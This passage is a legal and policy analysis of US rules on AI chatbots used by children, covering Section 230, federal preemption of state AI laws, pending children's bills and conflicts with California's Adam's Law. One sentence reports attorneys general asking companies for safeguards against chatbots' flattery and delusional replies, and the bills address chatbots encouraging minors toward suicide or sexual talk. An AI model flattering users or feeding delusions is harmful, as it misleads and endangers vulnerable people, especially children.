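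Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for text their AI systems generate. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that such text might fall outside Section 230, but the Supreme Court decided that case on other grounds. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so had no immunity. Under that reasoning, the argument against immunity is even stronger for a reply written by the company's own model. In 2025, however, the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Garcia case, but OpenAI included it among its defences in the Raines' lawsuit.

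If a company argues that an AI-generated reply is its own protected speech, it has a harder time claiming that someone else provided the reply. It can avoid this contradiction by relying instead on its users' right to receive the reply.

Ofcom treats replies from user-made characters as user-generated content, which gives platforms in the UK duties to protect children. If an American court classified the replies the same way, the platform might gain immunity.

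### The executive order and the drafts that would override state law

Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI regulation set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that it considers too burdensome, according to the ABA Journal. The order also directed officials to draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety. It did not cancel any state chatbot statute, because a president cannot repeal a state law.

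That exception covers the proposed legislation but does not clearly restrain the Justice Department in court. The department supported xAI against Minnesota, even though the state's ban protects children as well as adults. States therefore cannot assume that presenting a law as a child safety measure will protect it from federal challenge.

Congress has so far refused to broadly override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. In June 2026 the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, among other measures, in return for preemption of state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026).

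Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. State requirements for crisis protocols or hourly reminders would probably survive because they concern how a company offers a chatbot to the public. A rule against training a model to prolong children's conversations would be at greater risk of preemption.

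In September, senators were working on a separate bill that would require AI developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, such as biological and nuclear threats, and would override state AI laws. No text had appeared by the middle of that month (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the bill could remove state protections for teenagers without replacing them.

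### The children's bills in Congress

None of the main federal children's bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed. The last column of the table gives the effect on stricter state laws. For the GUARD Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, that column covers the bills as introduced, and later amendments may have changed the effect.

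| Bill | What it would do | Progress | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban companion chatbots for minors; ban all chatbots from sexual conversations with minors or encouraging them to kill themselves | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in spring 2026 | Would apparently survive |
| CHATBOT Act | Require parental consent, family accounts and crisis referrals | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August | Unclear |
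| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit memory | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August | Unclear |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Impose a duty of care on social media, games, messaging and video services | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August | Would survive |
| COPPA 2.0 | Extend data protection to teenagers under 17 | Senate passed it in March 2026 | Would probably survive |
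| KIDS Act | Require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and parental controls, including for chatbots | House passed it on 29 June, 267 to 117 | Would survive |

The GUARD Act, from Senator Josh Hawley, is the strictest of these bills, and the Miami Herald reports that the committee vote on it was unanimous. A complete ban on companion chatbots for minors would be hard to defend under *Brown*, because it would cover harmless conversations as well as sexual ones. The Kids Online Safety Act is the best known of the bills, but it would probably do little about standalone chatbots, which are not on Chairman Ted Cruz's list of the services it covers in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. *House and Senate get action on kids’ online safety* (2026) reports the March vote on COPPA 2.0.

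Even without a preemption clause, a federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both. Cruz's CHATBOT Act could create such a conflict with Adam's Law in California. The Act would require a company to notify the parents of a suicidal child who has a family account. Adam's Law allows this only if it would not put the child at risk of serious harm. If a boy in Los Angeles told a chatbot that his father beat him and that he wanted to die, federal law might require the alert that California law forbids, and federal law would prevail. Congress could avoid this by copying California's exception.

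In committee, Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow longer memory storage, for instance for language learning, while Senator Maria Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. The committee removed families' right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), an update from EPIC, a privacy group that still supports the bill.

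### Who wants a single federal rule?

Industry groups want one national standard instead of differing state laws. Without one, the strictest state could decide what children in the other 49 can use, even though voters there had no say in its law. This argument is strongest for rules that affect how a company trains its model.

Civil liberties groups object to many federal and state rules alike, so they are not natural allies of either side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the House's KIDS Act, and the EFF's McKinney (2026) calls it a "disjointed package" in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*. Joe Mullin, also of the EFF, argues that the bill would push services into checking ages even though it does not openly require them to, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). A company that is liable for what it should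 have known about a user's age will not simply trust the age the user enters.

Another concern is who decides what harms a child. Senator Edward Markey wrote the Youth AI Privacy Act and supports regulating chatbots, but he fears that officials could turn the Kids Online Safety Act against LGBTQ+ young people (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). A duty limited to named dangers, such as methods of suicide, would leave officials less room to do that.

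Many child safety advocates would rather have no federal law than a weak one. Roll Call reports that Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, warned at a National Center on Sexual Exploitation briefing that the KIDS Act would shield social media companies in court. Keeping stricter state laws would not fully address her concern, because a company could still tell a jury that it had met the federal standard.

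Events of the past two years support the state attorneys general's case for enforcing state AI laws. In May 2025, 40 of them opposed the ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. That December, 42 asked more than a dozen companies for better safeguards against flattery and delusional replies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state lawsuits followed in 2026. If the 2025 ban had passed and covered chatbots, the states might have had to wait for Congress, which has still not passed a chatbot law.

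The attorneys general have the better case on most of this. A federal minimum would help children in states that have no chatbot law, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat behind the House compromise, described the KIDS Act as "a floor, not the ceiling". Congress has a good reason to set a single national rule only where state laws would require changes to the model itself, or where complying with one state's law would make it impossible to comply with another's.
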